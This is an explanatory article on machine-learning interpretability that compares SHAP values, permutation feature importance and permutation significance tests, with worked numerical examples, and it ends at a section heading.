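# Permutation feature importance, permutation tests and SHAP: prediction impact, performance and statistical significance

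## Background: predictions, performance and chance

Feature importance is a loose term for scores that describe how much a machine-learning model, or the data behind it, depends on each input variable. SHAP values, one widely used kind, divide a single prediction among the inputs. Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when the values of one input are shuffled. Analysts often read either score as evidence that an input is really connected to the outcome, but that is a statistical claim and needs a significance test. One such test is the permutation test, which compares a result with what chance alone would produce. Permutation importance and the permutation test have little in common beyond the shuffling.

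### Models, labels and loss

Prediction starts from a table with one row per case, such as a patient, a house sale or a day of bicycle rentals. Most columns hold features, the input variables, and one holds the label, the true outcome that the model should predict. Many papers call features "covariates" or "variables" and call the label the "target" or "outcome". A model is a function f that turns the features of a row into a prediction. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) defines a learner as a procedure that takes a data set and some settings and returns one trained model f. The same learner returns a different model when it is run on different rows.

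A loss measures how wrong a prediction is. For numerical labels, the usual loss is squared error, (y − f(x))², where y is the label and f(x) is the prediction. The average loss over n rows, (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))², estimates the model's expected loss, which is its average loss over all the cases it could be given.

Training picks f to make the loss small on the training rows, so averaging the loss over those rows makes the model look better than it is. A fair estimate takes that average over held-out data, which are rows from the same source that were not used in training. Importance scores built on the loss have the same problem, so *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) advises computing permutation importance on test data, another name for held-out data. Ewald and colleagues cite a demonstration in which features of pure random noise, unrelated to the label, came out as important on the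 training rows.

### A running example

Three features, X1, X2 and X3, are independent of one another, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The label follows the rule

Y = 1.0·X1 + 0.2·X2 + 0·X3 + noise,

where the noise is independent of the features and has mean 0 and variance 1. X1 therefore matters a good deal to Y, X2 matters slightly, and X3 is useless. Statisticians call such a rule the data-generating process. Outside simulations it is generally unknown, as *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) notes in defining the term, and the analyst in this example cannot see it either.

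What the analyst has is 25 rows. A linear model, fitted to them by least squares, comes out as

f(x) = 1.0·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.3·x3,

with an intercept of 0. Take a row with x1 = 1, x2 = −1 and x3 = 2, on which the noise happens to be 0.4. Its label is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.2. The model's prediction is 1.0 − 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.5, and the squared error is 0.09.

The fitted coefficient is correct for X1 but half the true value for X2, and the useless X3 gets three times the weight of X2. These errors arose by chance, without any mistake by the analyst. With 25 rows and this much noise, a fitted coefficient is typically off by about 0.2, and an error of 0.3 is not unusual. The term 0.3·x3 entered the model because it lowers the loss on the 25 training rows, but it raises the expected loss on new rows.

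The three features in this example are independent, so a feature that helps predict the label on its own also helps alongside the other two. When features are correlated, a feature can carry information about the label on its own and yet add nothing once the others are known.

### Three questions about a feature

An analyst who asks whether X3 matters may want to know whether it affects the model's predictions. It does, because raising x3 by 1 on any row raises the prediction by 0.3. Checking this requires the model and some rows of data, but no labels. SHAP values address this question. A SHAP value is a feature's share of the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction. To score a feature across the whole model, analysts usually average the absolute values of its shares over many rows, which gives the mean absolute SHAP. Ewald and colleagues stress that neither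 quantity takes the true outcome into account. An inaccurate model also has SHAP values, and they don't show that it is inaccurate.

The analyst may instead want to know whether the model's accuracy depends on X3. This requires labels, because accuracy is measured against them. Permutation importance holds the model fixed, shuffles one column and records the rise in loss. In *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*, Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018) use "feature effect" for a feature's contribution to the prediction, including SHAP values, and "feature importance" only for its contribution to performance. In their biomedical example, researchers need to know both how a marker affects a model's prediction and how much it adds to the model's performance.

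Finally, the analyst may want to know whether the apparent link between X3 and the label is due to chance. A large SHAP value or permutation importance doesn't settle that by itself. The coefficient of 0.3 arose by chance in a sample of 25 rows, but an analyst who doesn't know the data-generating process can't see that and has to work out how often chance alone would produce a coefficient that large.

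### Where the scores came from

SHAP comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley asked what taking part in a cooperative game, where groups of players earn joint payoffs, is worth to a player. His paper, *A value for n-person games* (2009 online reprint), derives the only solution that satisfies three axioms. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds to the payoff on joining those who arrived before, taken over every order in which the players could arrive. Hart's *Shapley Value* (2008) describes it as a central solution concept in cooperative game theory, with applications in economics and politics.

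Several researchers later treated features as the players and a model's prediction as the payoff. Lundberg and Lee (2017) credited three such methods in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing methods for explaining predictions share one form, a sum with one term per feature, and that only Shapley's formula gives terms with three properties they considered desirable. They called the result SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations.

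Permutation importance began with random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree trains on a random draw of the rows, which leaves some "out-of-bag" rows it did not train on. In *Random Forests* (2001), Breiman shuffled one feature at a time in those rows and reported the percentage rise in misclassifications. One of his data sets contained the yes-or-no votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues, with party as the label. Shuffling the votes on one particular issue tripled the error. A forest that used only that issue misclassified 4.3% of the test cases, about the same as a forest that used all 16.

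Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) extended the method from forests to any kind of model in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. Breiman had scrambled inputs to each tree, but they scramble an input to the whole model, so the method uses only the model's predictions. Their main measure, "model reliance", is a ratio. A value of 2 means that the loss doubles when the feature is scrambled, and a value of 1 means that the loss stays the same. They distinguish this measure from the older practice of retraining without the feature and comparing the two losses. That comparison involves two models, and in their view it does not measure how much either one relies on the feature.

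Researchers still use the word "importance" inconsistently. Lundberg and Lee call a SHAP value an "importance value", which Casalicchio and colleagues would not. A chart headed "feature importance" may show a feature's impact on predictions or on performance, so the reader has to check which.

### Chance, null hypotheses and p-values

Suppose a coin comes up heads nine times in ten tosses. To judge whether it is biased, a statistician first assumes that it is fair, which is the null hypothesis. The number of heads is the test statistic, the quantity used as evidence. The null distribution gives the probability of each possible value of the statistic when the null hypothesis is true. For a fair coin, 11 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten tosses contain nine or more heads. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a statistic at least as extreme as the one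 observed. Here it is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. If nine tails would have been just as suspicious, the statistician also counts the 11 sequences with nine or more tails, and the p-value is about 0.021.

The null hypothesis for a feature is that it has no association with the label, for instance that X3 carries no information about Y. The test statistic can be almost any number computed from the data, such as a correlation, a regression coefficient, a permutation importance or a mean absolute SHAP value. The null distribution is harder to obtain, because features and labels seldom follow a distribution as simple as a fair coin's. A permutation test builds one by recomputing the statistic on many shuffled copies of the data. Statisticians developed this idea in the 1930s.

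The score and the null distribution are therefore separate choices. Permutation importance shuffles a column to measure the rise in loss. If the loss rises by 0.07, the analyst cannot compute a p-value without knowing how large a rise a useless feature tends to produce in data of that size. The definition of SHAP does not include a significance test either, but an analyst can add one by working out the distribution of mean absolute SHAP values under a null hypothesis.

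P-values are calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.02 therefore does not mean that the hypothesis has a 2% chance of being true, though this is a common misreading. P-values are also often mistaken for measures of effect size, which they are not. Fisher and colleagues note that null hypothesis tests in general may identify a relationship without describing its strength. With a million rows, a test can return a tiny p-value for a feature of no practical use, and with 25 rows it can easily miss X2, whose effect on Y is small but real.

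### What a claim is about

The claim "X3 is important" can be about a fixed model, a learner, or the data-generating process (the population), and it can be true of one and false of another. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a package for the statistical language R, distinguishes these three targets. The running example shows how they differ.

| Target of the claim | What it covers | X3 in the running example |
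|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | One trained function f, exactly as it stands | The coefficient is 0.3, so the predictions move with X3 |
| Learner | The training procedure, applied to new samples of a given size | Least squares on fresh sets of 25 rows gives X3 coefficients scattered around 0 |
| Population | The real relation between features and label | X3 has no association with Y |

Each target requires a different procedure. For a fixed model, one set of held-out rows is enough. A claim about a learner usually requires retraining on many resampled data sets, because a single trained model is only one of those the learner could have produced. A claim about the population concerns the best possible prediction function. Under squared error, that function gives the average label for each combination of feature values, which in the example is 1.0·X1 + 0.2·X2. In practice, this function is unknown.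 Burk and colleagues suggest approximating it with a strong learner, tuned over many types of model, and concede that this is then much like studying a learner but takes more computation.

Mixing up the targets makes results look more certain than they are. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Golchian and Wright, 2025) applies the distinction to both permutation importance and mean absolute SHAP. An analyst can score one model on more held-out rows until the score barely changes, but that precision applies only to that model. If the score is used as an estimate for the population, its variance is understated, because the calculation leaves out how much the model would change with other training data. In the example, adding held-out rows would never show that X3's coefficient might as easily have been −0.3.

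More training data does not fully remove the difficulty, because several models can predict about equally well while using different features. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. One good model may rely heavily on a feature that another does not need, and a score from either model alone does not show this. Fisher and colleagues therefore report the range of a feature's importance over all the well-performing models in a class.

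Even a correct claim about the population describes an association, which may not be causal. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants to both predict and treat a disease. Symptoms may predict the disease very well, but treating them does not cure it. Showing what an intervention would do requires an experiment or causal knowledge from outside the data.

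## Computing SHAP values to see what moves the predictions

To divide a prediction among the features, Shapley's formula needs to know what the model would predict from only some of them. Let S be any subset of the features, and let v(S) be the prediction when the model has only the features in S to go on. Papers call S a coalition and v the value function. For a model with M features, the SHAP value of feature j is

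φⱼ = Σ w(S) · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)], where w(S) = |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!

The sum runs over every subset S of the other features, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term in square brackets is the prediction with feature j minus the prediction without it. The weights w(S) add up to 1, so a SHAP value is a weighted average of these differences.

For M features, each subset size gets the same total weight, 1/M, and the subsets of that size share it equally. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) write out the sum for three features in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. The difference that X1 makes has weight 1/3 when X2 and X3 are both absent, 1/6 when only X2 is present, 1/6 when only X3 is present, and 1/3 when both are present. This weighted sum equals Shapley's average over all orderings of the features.

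### Filling in the absent features

Most models cannot make a prediction from an incomplete row. Lundberg and Lee describe an older method that trains a separate model on each subset of the features, which takes about a thousand models for ten features. SHAP normally uses one trained model and fills in the missing values from background data. To compute v(S), the analyst takes the row being explained, keeps its values for the features in S, copies the other values from a background row, and runs the model, then repeats this for many background rows and averages the predictions. When S is empty, v(S) is the model's average prediction, and when S contains every feature, it is the actual prediction f(x).

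Because there is no retraining, the scores describe a fixed model.

The formula has four properties, which Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) set out in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*:

- Efficiency: the SHAP values of a row add up to its prediction minus the average prediction.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset have equal SHAP values.
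- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any subset has a SHAP value of 0.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two other models, its SHAP values are the sums of theirs, and doubling a model's output doubles its SHAP values.

These amount to Shapley's three axioms, one of which covers both efficiency and null players.

### Two models worked by hand

The example model is f = x1·x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The row to explain is (1, 1), and its prediction is 1.

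| Features the model has | Calculation | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Average of x1·x2 over the four equally likely rows | 0.25 |
| X1 only | Average of 1·x2 | 0.5 |
| X2 only | Average of x1·1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1·1 | 1 |

X1 adds 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 when it comes first and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when it comes second. With two features, each case has weight 1/2, so the SHAP value of X1 is 0.375. The SHAP value of X2 is also 0.375, by the same calculation. The two values sum to 0.75, which is the prediction of 1 minus the average prediction of 0.25.

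On the row (0, 1), the prediction is 0. The SHAP values are −0.375 for X1 and +0.125 for X2, which add up to −0.25. X2's SHAP value is positive even though the prediction is 0, because X2 = 1 raises the expected product when X1 is unknown.

SHAP values are simpler to compute for linear models, because a feature adds the same amount to every subset of the other features. Its SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. In the running example, f(x) = 1.0·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.3·x3 and all the means are 0, so the SHAP value is the coefficient times the feature value. The row with x1 = 1, x2 = −1 and x3 = 2 has SHAP values of 1.0, −0.1 and 0.6. These add up to the prediction of 1.5, because the average prediction is 0.

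In practice, the means come from the background data. With 25 background rows, the average of X1 typically differs from 0 by about 0.2, so X1's SHAP value for this row differs from 1.0 by the same amount. Deliberately choosing a different background changes what the row is compared with. If X3 averaged 2 in the background, its SHAP value for this row would be 0, because the row's value of 2 would equal the average.

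If the features in the running example follow a standard normal distribution, each has a mean absolute value of √(2/π), or about 0.80. The mean absolute SHAP values are then about 0.80 for X1, 0.08 for X2 and 0.24 for X3. The useless X3 scores three times as high as X2 because its weight in the fitted model is three times as large.

Whitehouse and colleagues name the mean squared SHAP value as the other common summary. Here it is 1.0 for X1, 0.01 for X2 and 0.09 for X3. The order is the same as with the mean absolute SHAP value, but squaring widens the gaps. X1 scores about 3 times as high as X3 on the absolute measure and 11 times as high on the squared one.

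### Marginal or conditional value function

There are two ways of filling in the absent features. The marginal version, also called interventional, draws them from the background data without regard to the known features, as in the procedure above. The conditional version, also called observational, draws them only from cases that agree with the known features:

marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]
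conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Here E is an average over the data, x_S is the row's values on the features in S, and X_rest is the other features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods, and that these two value functions agree only when the features are independent. The features in the running example are independent, so the choice makes no difference there.

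The versions come apart most sharply in an example by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The model is f = x1, and X2 is an exact copy of X1. Both are 0 or 1 with equal chance. On the row (1, 1) the subset values are:

| Features the model has | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X1 only | 1 | 1 |
| X2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
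| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only in the third line. In the conditional version, the expected prediction given X2 = 1 rises to 1, because X2 = 1 implies X1 = 1. X1 and X2 therefore each get ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, so X2 gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it. In the marginal version, X1 gets 0.5 and X2 gets 0.

This does not violate the null player property, which is defined in terms of v. In the conditional version, X2 changes v even though f never uses it, so X2 is not a null player.

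A weaker correlation moves the credit part of the way. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses the model f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 and the row (1, 1, 1), with normally distributed features of mean 0 and variance 1. If the features are independent, the SHAP values are 1, 2 and 3. If X2 and X3 have a correlation of 0.8, the conditional values work out at 1, 2.4 and 2.6, while the marginal values stay at 1, 2 and 3.

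Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal version on causal grounds. The inputs of a program cause its output, however the features are related in the outside world. To find an input's effect, one sets it to a value and leaves the others as they were, which is what the marginal average does. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average and used the marginal one as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal average is the right quantity and that it was a mistake to work on estimating the conditional one more accurately.

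Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict loan default, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and set the top features to their means one by one, up to ten. The marginal ranking cut the predicted risk far more than the conditional ranking. This result was nearly inevitable, because in a logistic regression the marginal SHAP value is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the feature is set to its mean. The experiment confirms that marginal SHAP values describe how the model uses its inputs, which is what a rejected applicant needs to know.

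The argument for the conditional version is that the marginal one can run the model on unrealistic rows. Aas and colleagues point out that features are very rarely independent in practice, and that treating them as independent can give very wrong explanations. In the copy example, the marginal calculation runs the model on the row (1, 0), which never occurs. This does no harm with f = x1, but a flexible model may predict anything on rows unlike its training data, and those predictions then enter the SHAP values.

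Conditional SHAP values can also help an analyst who wants to learn about the real world more than about one model. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal ones, because the conditional values also gave some credit to genes the lasso had dropped. When the researchers instead fitted an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, the marginal values also spread credit over those features.

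Conditional SHAP values can also help check for bias, because they can give credit to features a model doesn't use. In the same paper, a model of five-year mortality among 25,535 people did not include body mass index, but conditional SHAP values still gave it credit because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. Similar credit for an excluded sensitive feature, such as race, would show that the model might be relying on it indirectly.

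The conditional version is harder to compute because it needs the distribution of the absent features given the known ones, which is seldom available. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that its results are highly sensitive to sparse data. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of several SHAP versions with human analysts, the conditional version made the analysts significantly more confident but not more accurate. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice between the marginal and conditional versions a catch-22. Chen and colleagues consider that the choice depends on the purpose. The marginal version is better suited to explaining what moves a fixed model's predictions, but it depends on how the model behaves away from the data.

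Researchers disagree about which version of SHAP is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as the standard one, while Whitehouse and colleagues say the marginal version has become dominant and that the most common software uses it. A paper that reports "SHAP values" without naming the version could mean either.

### Exact or approximate computation

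The formula requires v(S) for all 2^M subsets, which means 8 for three features, 1,024 for ten, and more than a billion for thirty. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for computing the full sum at about ten features.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, approximates the sum and works with any model. It relies on the fact that SHAP values are also the solution of a weighted regression. The procedure for one row is as follows:

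1. Draw subsets of features at random. A subset of s features has a probability proportional to (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size.
2. For each subset drawn, compute v(S) by filling in the absent features from the background rows and averaging the predictions.
3. Regress these averages on M columns of zeros and ones that record which features each subset contains. Fix the intercept at the average prediction, and make the coefficients add up to the prediction minus that average.
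4. Read off the coefficients, which are the estimated SHAP values.

The probabilities in step 1 are highest for very small and very large subsets. With ten features, any particular one-feature subset is 70 times as likely to be drawn as any particular five-feature subset. In the example f = x1·x2, the only subsets that can be drawn are X1 alone and X2 alone. Each has a value 0.25 above the intercept, but the coefficients must add up to 0.75, so the regression gives 0.375 to each feature, as before.

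Because the subsets are drawn at random, two runs can give slightly different values. Using more samples lowers the variance. The version in RAPIDS, a set of software libraries for graphics processors, evaluates 2M + 2,048 samples per prediction by default, where M is the number of features, so a model with thirty features gets 2,108. The package described in R Documentation's *Kernel SHAP* uses every subset when there are eight features or fewer. Its results are then exact for the chosen background data, though a different background would still give different values.

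TreeSHAP computes exact SHAP values for decision trees and for models that add up the outputs of many trees, such as random forests. A tree sends each row through a series of splits, each on one feature, until the row reaches a leaf that holds a prediction. *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) explains how the original algorithm handles missing features. When a split uses a known feature, the algorithm follows the branch the row would take. When the feature is missing, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training rows that went that way.

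Doing this separately for every subset would still take exponential time. The algorithm in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) goes through each tree once for all subsets and records what proportion of them would reach each leaf. It keeps separate counts for each subset size, because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on size. The running time grows with T·L·D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives the running time of the direct method as T·L·M·2^M, where M is the number of features. For 100 trees with 64 leaves, a depth of 6 and 30 features, the tree algorithm takes about 230,000 steps and the direct method about 200 trillion. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later reduced the D² to D. By linearity, a forest's SHAP values are the sums of its trees' SHAP values.

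A faster method uses only the order in which the tree splits, and credits each feature with the change in the expected prediction at its splits. Unlike SHAP, this method is not consistent, meaning that a feature's score can fall when the model is changed so that the feature matters more. Loecher and Wu (2021), in *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems*, compared the two methods on 164 classification data sets. For random forests, the scores were so strongly correlated that they led to very similar rankings. Averaging over all orderings guarantees the four properties, but it seldom changed which features ranked highest on these data.

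"Exact" here refers to the sum over subsets, and the analyst still has to choose a value function. The branch-weighting rule is neither the marginal nor the true conditional version. The share of rows at a split reflects only the rows that reached it, so the rule captures only some of the dependence between features. Aas and colleagues found that it can estimate conditional SHAP values very inaccurately. The tree explainer in Python's SHAP library also offers the marginal version. According to its documentation, it uses that version by default when the analyst supplies background data and the branch-weighting rule otherwise. Two analysts with the same forest can therefore get different SHAP values because only one of them supplied background data.

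### What the scores can answer

SHAP values explain the prediction for one row at a time by comparing it with the average prediction. Aas and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the probability that a person will crash their car. The person's SHAP values add up to the difference between that probability and the mean over everyone with a driving licence. Each value shows how much one feature raised or lowered the person's prediction relative to that mean.

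The sign of a SHAP value shows whether a feature's value raises or lowers the prediction relative to the background, and it is easily mistaken for the sign of the model's slope. In the running example, X2 has a positive coefficient, but its SHAP value is −0.1 on the row where x2 = −1. The value of X2 is below average there, which lowers the prediction, although raising x2 would raise it.

The size of a SHAP value is in the units of the model's output. For many boosted-tree classifiers, the tree explainer by default uses the raw output, which is the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of the outcome). A SHAP value of 0.5 on that scale raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but raises a probability of 0.95 only to 0.97.

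The formula doesn't use the labels, so they influence SHAP values only through training. Replacing every label in the table after training would leave all the SHAP values, and therefore the mean absolute SHAP, unchanged. For instance, changing the label on the example row from 1.2 to −5 would raise the squared error from 0.09 to 42.25, but the SHAP values would still be 1.0, −0.1 and 0.6.

So a feature can have a large SHAP value without improving accuracy. On the same row, X3 adds 0.6 to the prediction, raising it from 0.9 to 1.5. The label is 1.2, so the squared error is 0.3² = 0.09 with or without X3. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (2022), which applies Shapley's formula to performance measures, points out more generally that the sign of a SHAP value does not show whether the feature helped. A feature that lowers the prediction reduces the error when the label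 is low and increases it when the label is high.

Mean absolute SHAP can never be negative, because averaging absolute values removes the direction of each effect. A pure noise feature therefore gets a positive score if an overfitted model uses it, as with X3. The score of 0.24 also comes without an uncertainty estimate, and confidence intervals for it require separate methods. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), a study of cooperation experiments, reports permutation importance alongside SHAP values to cover accuracy in new data as well.

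### When a score of zero is misleading

Researchers often use mean absolute SHAP to decide which features to keep. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists published examples, including a study of wastewater treatment that singled out 4 of 32 features. The paper shows that even a feature with a score of exactly zero can affect the model's output. In its counterexample, the data lie on a ring in two dimensions, and the function depends on Feature 1 within the ring, but the marginal SHAP value for that feature is 0 at every point of the data.

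Four points are enough to show how this can happen. Let the data be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally likely, and let the model be f = x1·(1 − 4·x2²). The prediction is 1 at (1, 0) and −1 at (−1, 0), and these two rows differ only in X1. For the row (1, 0), the average prediction is 0. With X1 alone known, X2 is 0 in half of the background rows, where f = 1, and ±1 in the other half, where f = −3, so the average is −1. With X2 alone known the average is 0, and with both it is 1. The SHAP value of X1 is

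½(−1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 0.

X1's SHAP value is also 0 on the other three rows, so its mean absolute SHAP is 0 and all of the attribution goes to X2. The −3 comes from the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), which never occur in the data. The conditional version doesn't use those rows and attributes the full 1 to X1 on the row (1, 0).

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their ring function by using a linear program, an optimisation method, to search for values off the ring that would cancel the effect on it. The example proves that a zero can be misleading, but it does not show how often trained models behave this way.

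Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the table separately before computing SHAP values, and use the shuffled table for both the rows to explain and the background. Each column keeps its values, but any combination of values across columns can now occur. In the four-point example, rows such as (1, 1) appear, where the SHAP value of X1 is ½(−1 − 0) + ½(−3 − 0) = −2. The mean absolute SHAP of X1 rises from 0 to 0.5.

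They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is 0 on all these combinations, the model does not depend on that feature on any of them. The guarantee is weaker for a score that is small but not zero. If the model has M features and outputs between 0 and 1, and the feature scores at most ε on the shuffled data, then some function that does not use the feature matches the model with a mean squared difference below M²ε. With ten features and a score of 0.001, that limit is 0.1, which allows a typical gap of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average is also taken over the shuffled rows, and realistic rows may be only a small part of these. A similar result holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for its sampling error. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for eliminating features, and offer the shuffling as a correction for people who already use SHAP for this purpose.

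This shuffling does not produce a null distribution, so the check yields no p-value.

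## Computing permutation importance to see what performance depends on

Permutation importance takes a trained model, a table of held-out rows with their labels, and a loss or some other performance metric. The computation needs predictions but no retraining:

1. Run the model on the rows and record its average loss.
2. Shuffle the column of one feature, and leave the labels and the other columns as they are.
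3. Run the same model on the altered table and record the average loss again.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh shuffles of that column, and average the differences.
6. Put the original column back and move on to the next feature.

If L is the loss on the intact rows and Lⱼₖ is the loss after shuffle k of feature j, the score from K shuffles is

PIⱼ = (1/K) Σ Lⱼₖ − L.

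scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, part of the user guide to a widely used Python library, gives the same steps for metrics such as accuracy, where higher is better. It subtracts the shuffled score from the original one, so a positive result still means that shuffling hurt the model.

*Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)*, a set of lecture slides from the Munich statistics group SLDS-LMU, gives an example with three rows of data. Before shuffling, the losses on the rows are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.10. The first shuffle swaps the feature's values in the first two rows, and the losses become 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10. The average increase in loss is (0.65 + 0.15 + 0)/3 = 0.267. A second shuffle gives an average increase of 0.4, so the feature's importance score, averaged over the two shuffles, is 0.333.

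The third row adds nothing in the first shuffle because it keeps its own value. A random shuffle leaves one row in place on average, which makes the score 4% too low with 25 rows and negligibly too low with thousands. Fisher and colleagues avoid this by pairing each row with the feature value of every other row, giving 600 pairs for 25 rows. They show that this is equivalent to using all possible shuffles and leaving out the rows that stay in place.

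### Output from a real model

scikit-learn demonstrates the method on diabetes patients, with the progression of the disease as the label. The model is a ridge regression, a linear model whose training penalises large coefficients. On held-out rows it has an R² of 0.356. R² is the share of the label's variance that the predictions account for, so a model that always predicts the average label scores 0. These are the results of 30 shuffles per feature, each with its standard deviation over the shuffles:

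| Feature | Fall in R² | Rise in mean squared error | Rise in mean absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| s5 (a blood measurement) | 0.204 ± 0.050 | 1,014 ± 246 | 0.081 ± 0.020 |
| Body mass index | 0.176 ± 0.048 | 873 ± 240 | 0.064 ± 0.015 |
| Blood pressure | 0.088 ± 0.033 | 439 ± 163 | 0.029 ± 0.010 |
| Sex | 0.056 ± 0.023 | 277 ± 115 | not listed |

The code lists only features whose average score is more than twice the standard deviation. Sex meets that cut-off on two of the three metrics.

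The first two columns of results contain the same information, because R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the labels. That variance is about 4,970 here, so a rise of 1,014 in the mean squared error is a fall of 1,014/4,970 = 0.204 in R². The four falls in R² add up to 0.524, more than the model's whole R² of 0.356, so permutation importances are not shares of the model's performance.

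### Choosing a metric, and a difference or a ratio

In the diabetes example, features rank in roughly the same order under all three metrics, but the guide warns that this is not guaranteed, particularly when one class is much rarer than the other. In *FORTE*, Arun, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe a system at Pinterest, the image-sharing site, that looks for features the company's models can do without. They shuffled 189 groups of features together in a model that predicts, among other things, whether a user will click through to a page. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, rose by 2.0%. Its PR-AUC, a metric that gives more weight to how many of the top-ranked cases are positive, fell by 3.8%. Judged by AUC alone, the model could do without these features, even though its PR-AUC depended on them.

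The analyst can also divide the two losses instead of subtracting them. In the diabetes example, the mean squared error rises from about 3,200 to 4,214 when s5 is permuted, a ratio of 1.32. Fisher and colleagues define their main measure as a ratio so that it doesn't depend on the scale of the label. Casalicchio and colleagues note that the ratio becomes numerically unstable when the original loss is close to zero. For example, a rise from 0.001 to 0.011 is a ratio of 11 but a difference of only 0.01. Fisher and colleagues also suggest dividing the difference by the variance of the label, which for squared error gives the fall in R².

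### A linear model worked by hand

For a linear model with independent features and squared error, the expected score on fresh data has a simple formula. Take a feature X with mean 0 and variance 1, whose coefficient is b in the data-generating process and β in the fitted model. Write the label as bX + U and the prediction as βX + V, where U and V are everything else in each. After the shuffle, the model receives X′, the value from another row. The errors and their expected squares are:

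intact column: (b − β)X + (U − V), with expected square (b − β)² + E(U − V)²
shuffled column: bX − βX′ + (U − V), with expected square b² + β² + E(U − V)²

The cross terms disappear because X, X′ and U − V are independent of one another and X has mean 0. Subtracting the first expected square from the second gives

b² + β² − (b − β)² = 2βb.

Fisher and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for correlated features. If the variance of X is not 1, the score is 2βb times the variance.

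In the running example, the fitted model's expected loss is 1.10. The noise in the label accounts for 1, the error in X2's coefficient adds 0.1² = 0.01, and the error in X3's adds 0.3² = 0.09.

| Feature | Fitted β | True b | Loss after shuffling | Difference (2βb) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.10 | 2.0 | 2.82 |
| X2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.14 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| X3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.10 | 0 | 1.00 |

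The factor of 2 arises because shuffling both removes the right value of X1 and gives the model a wrong one. Setting X1 to its mean of 0 on every row would raise the loss by only 1.0. Because of this doubling, the scores can add up to more than the model's total performance. Here they add up to 2.04, but the model's loss is only 0.94 lower than the loss from always predicting the average label.

X3 scores 0 because its column is noise both before and after the shuffle. The score doesn't show that removing the term 0.3·x3 from the model would lower the expected loss from 1.10 to 1.01.

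### Negative scores

A negative score means that the model did better with the shuffled column than with the real one. By the formula, this happens when β and b have opposite signs. If fitting the model to the 25 training rows had given X2 a coefficient of −0.1 instead of 0.1, shuffling the column would lower the loss from 1.18 to 1.14, and the score would be 2 · (−0.1) · 0.2 = −0.04. Fitted coefficients in this example are typically off by about 0.2, so X2 would get the wrong sign in roughly one training sample out of six.

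Fisher and colleagues note that such a model is usually not the best available, since another model that doesn't rely on the feature often performs at least as well. Here, setting the coefficient of X2 to 0 would reduce the loss to 1.13.

Small negative scores also arise by chance in the held-out rows. The expected score of X3 is 0, but on 100 held-out rows its score typically differs from 0 by about 0.06 and is negative about half the time, so a score of −0.03 could easily be due to chance. A clearly negative score that persists on fresh rows suggests that the model has learned a relation that doesn't hold in the new data.

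### Shuffling one feature or a group

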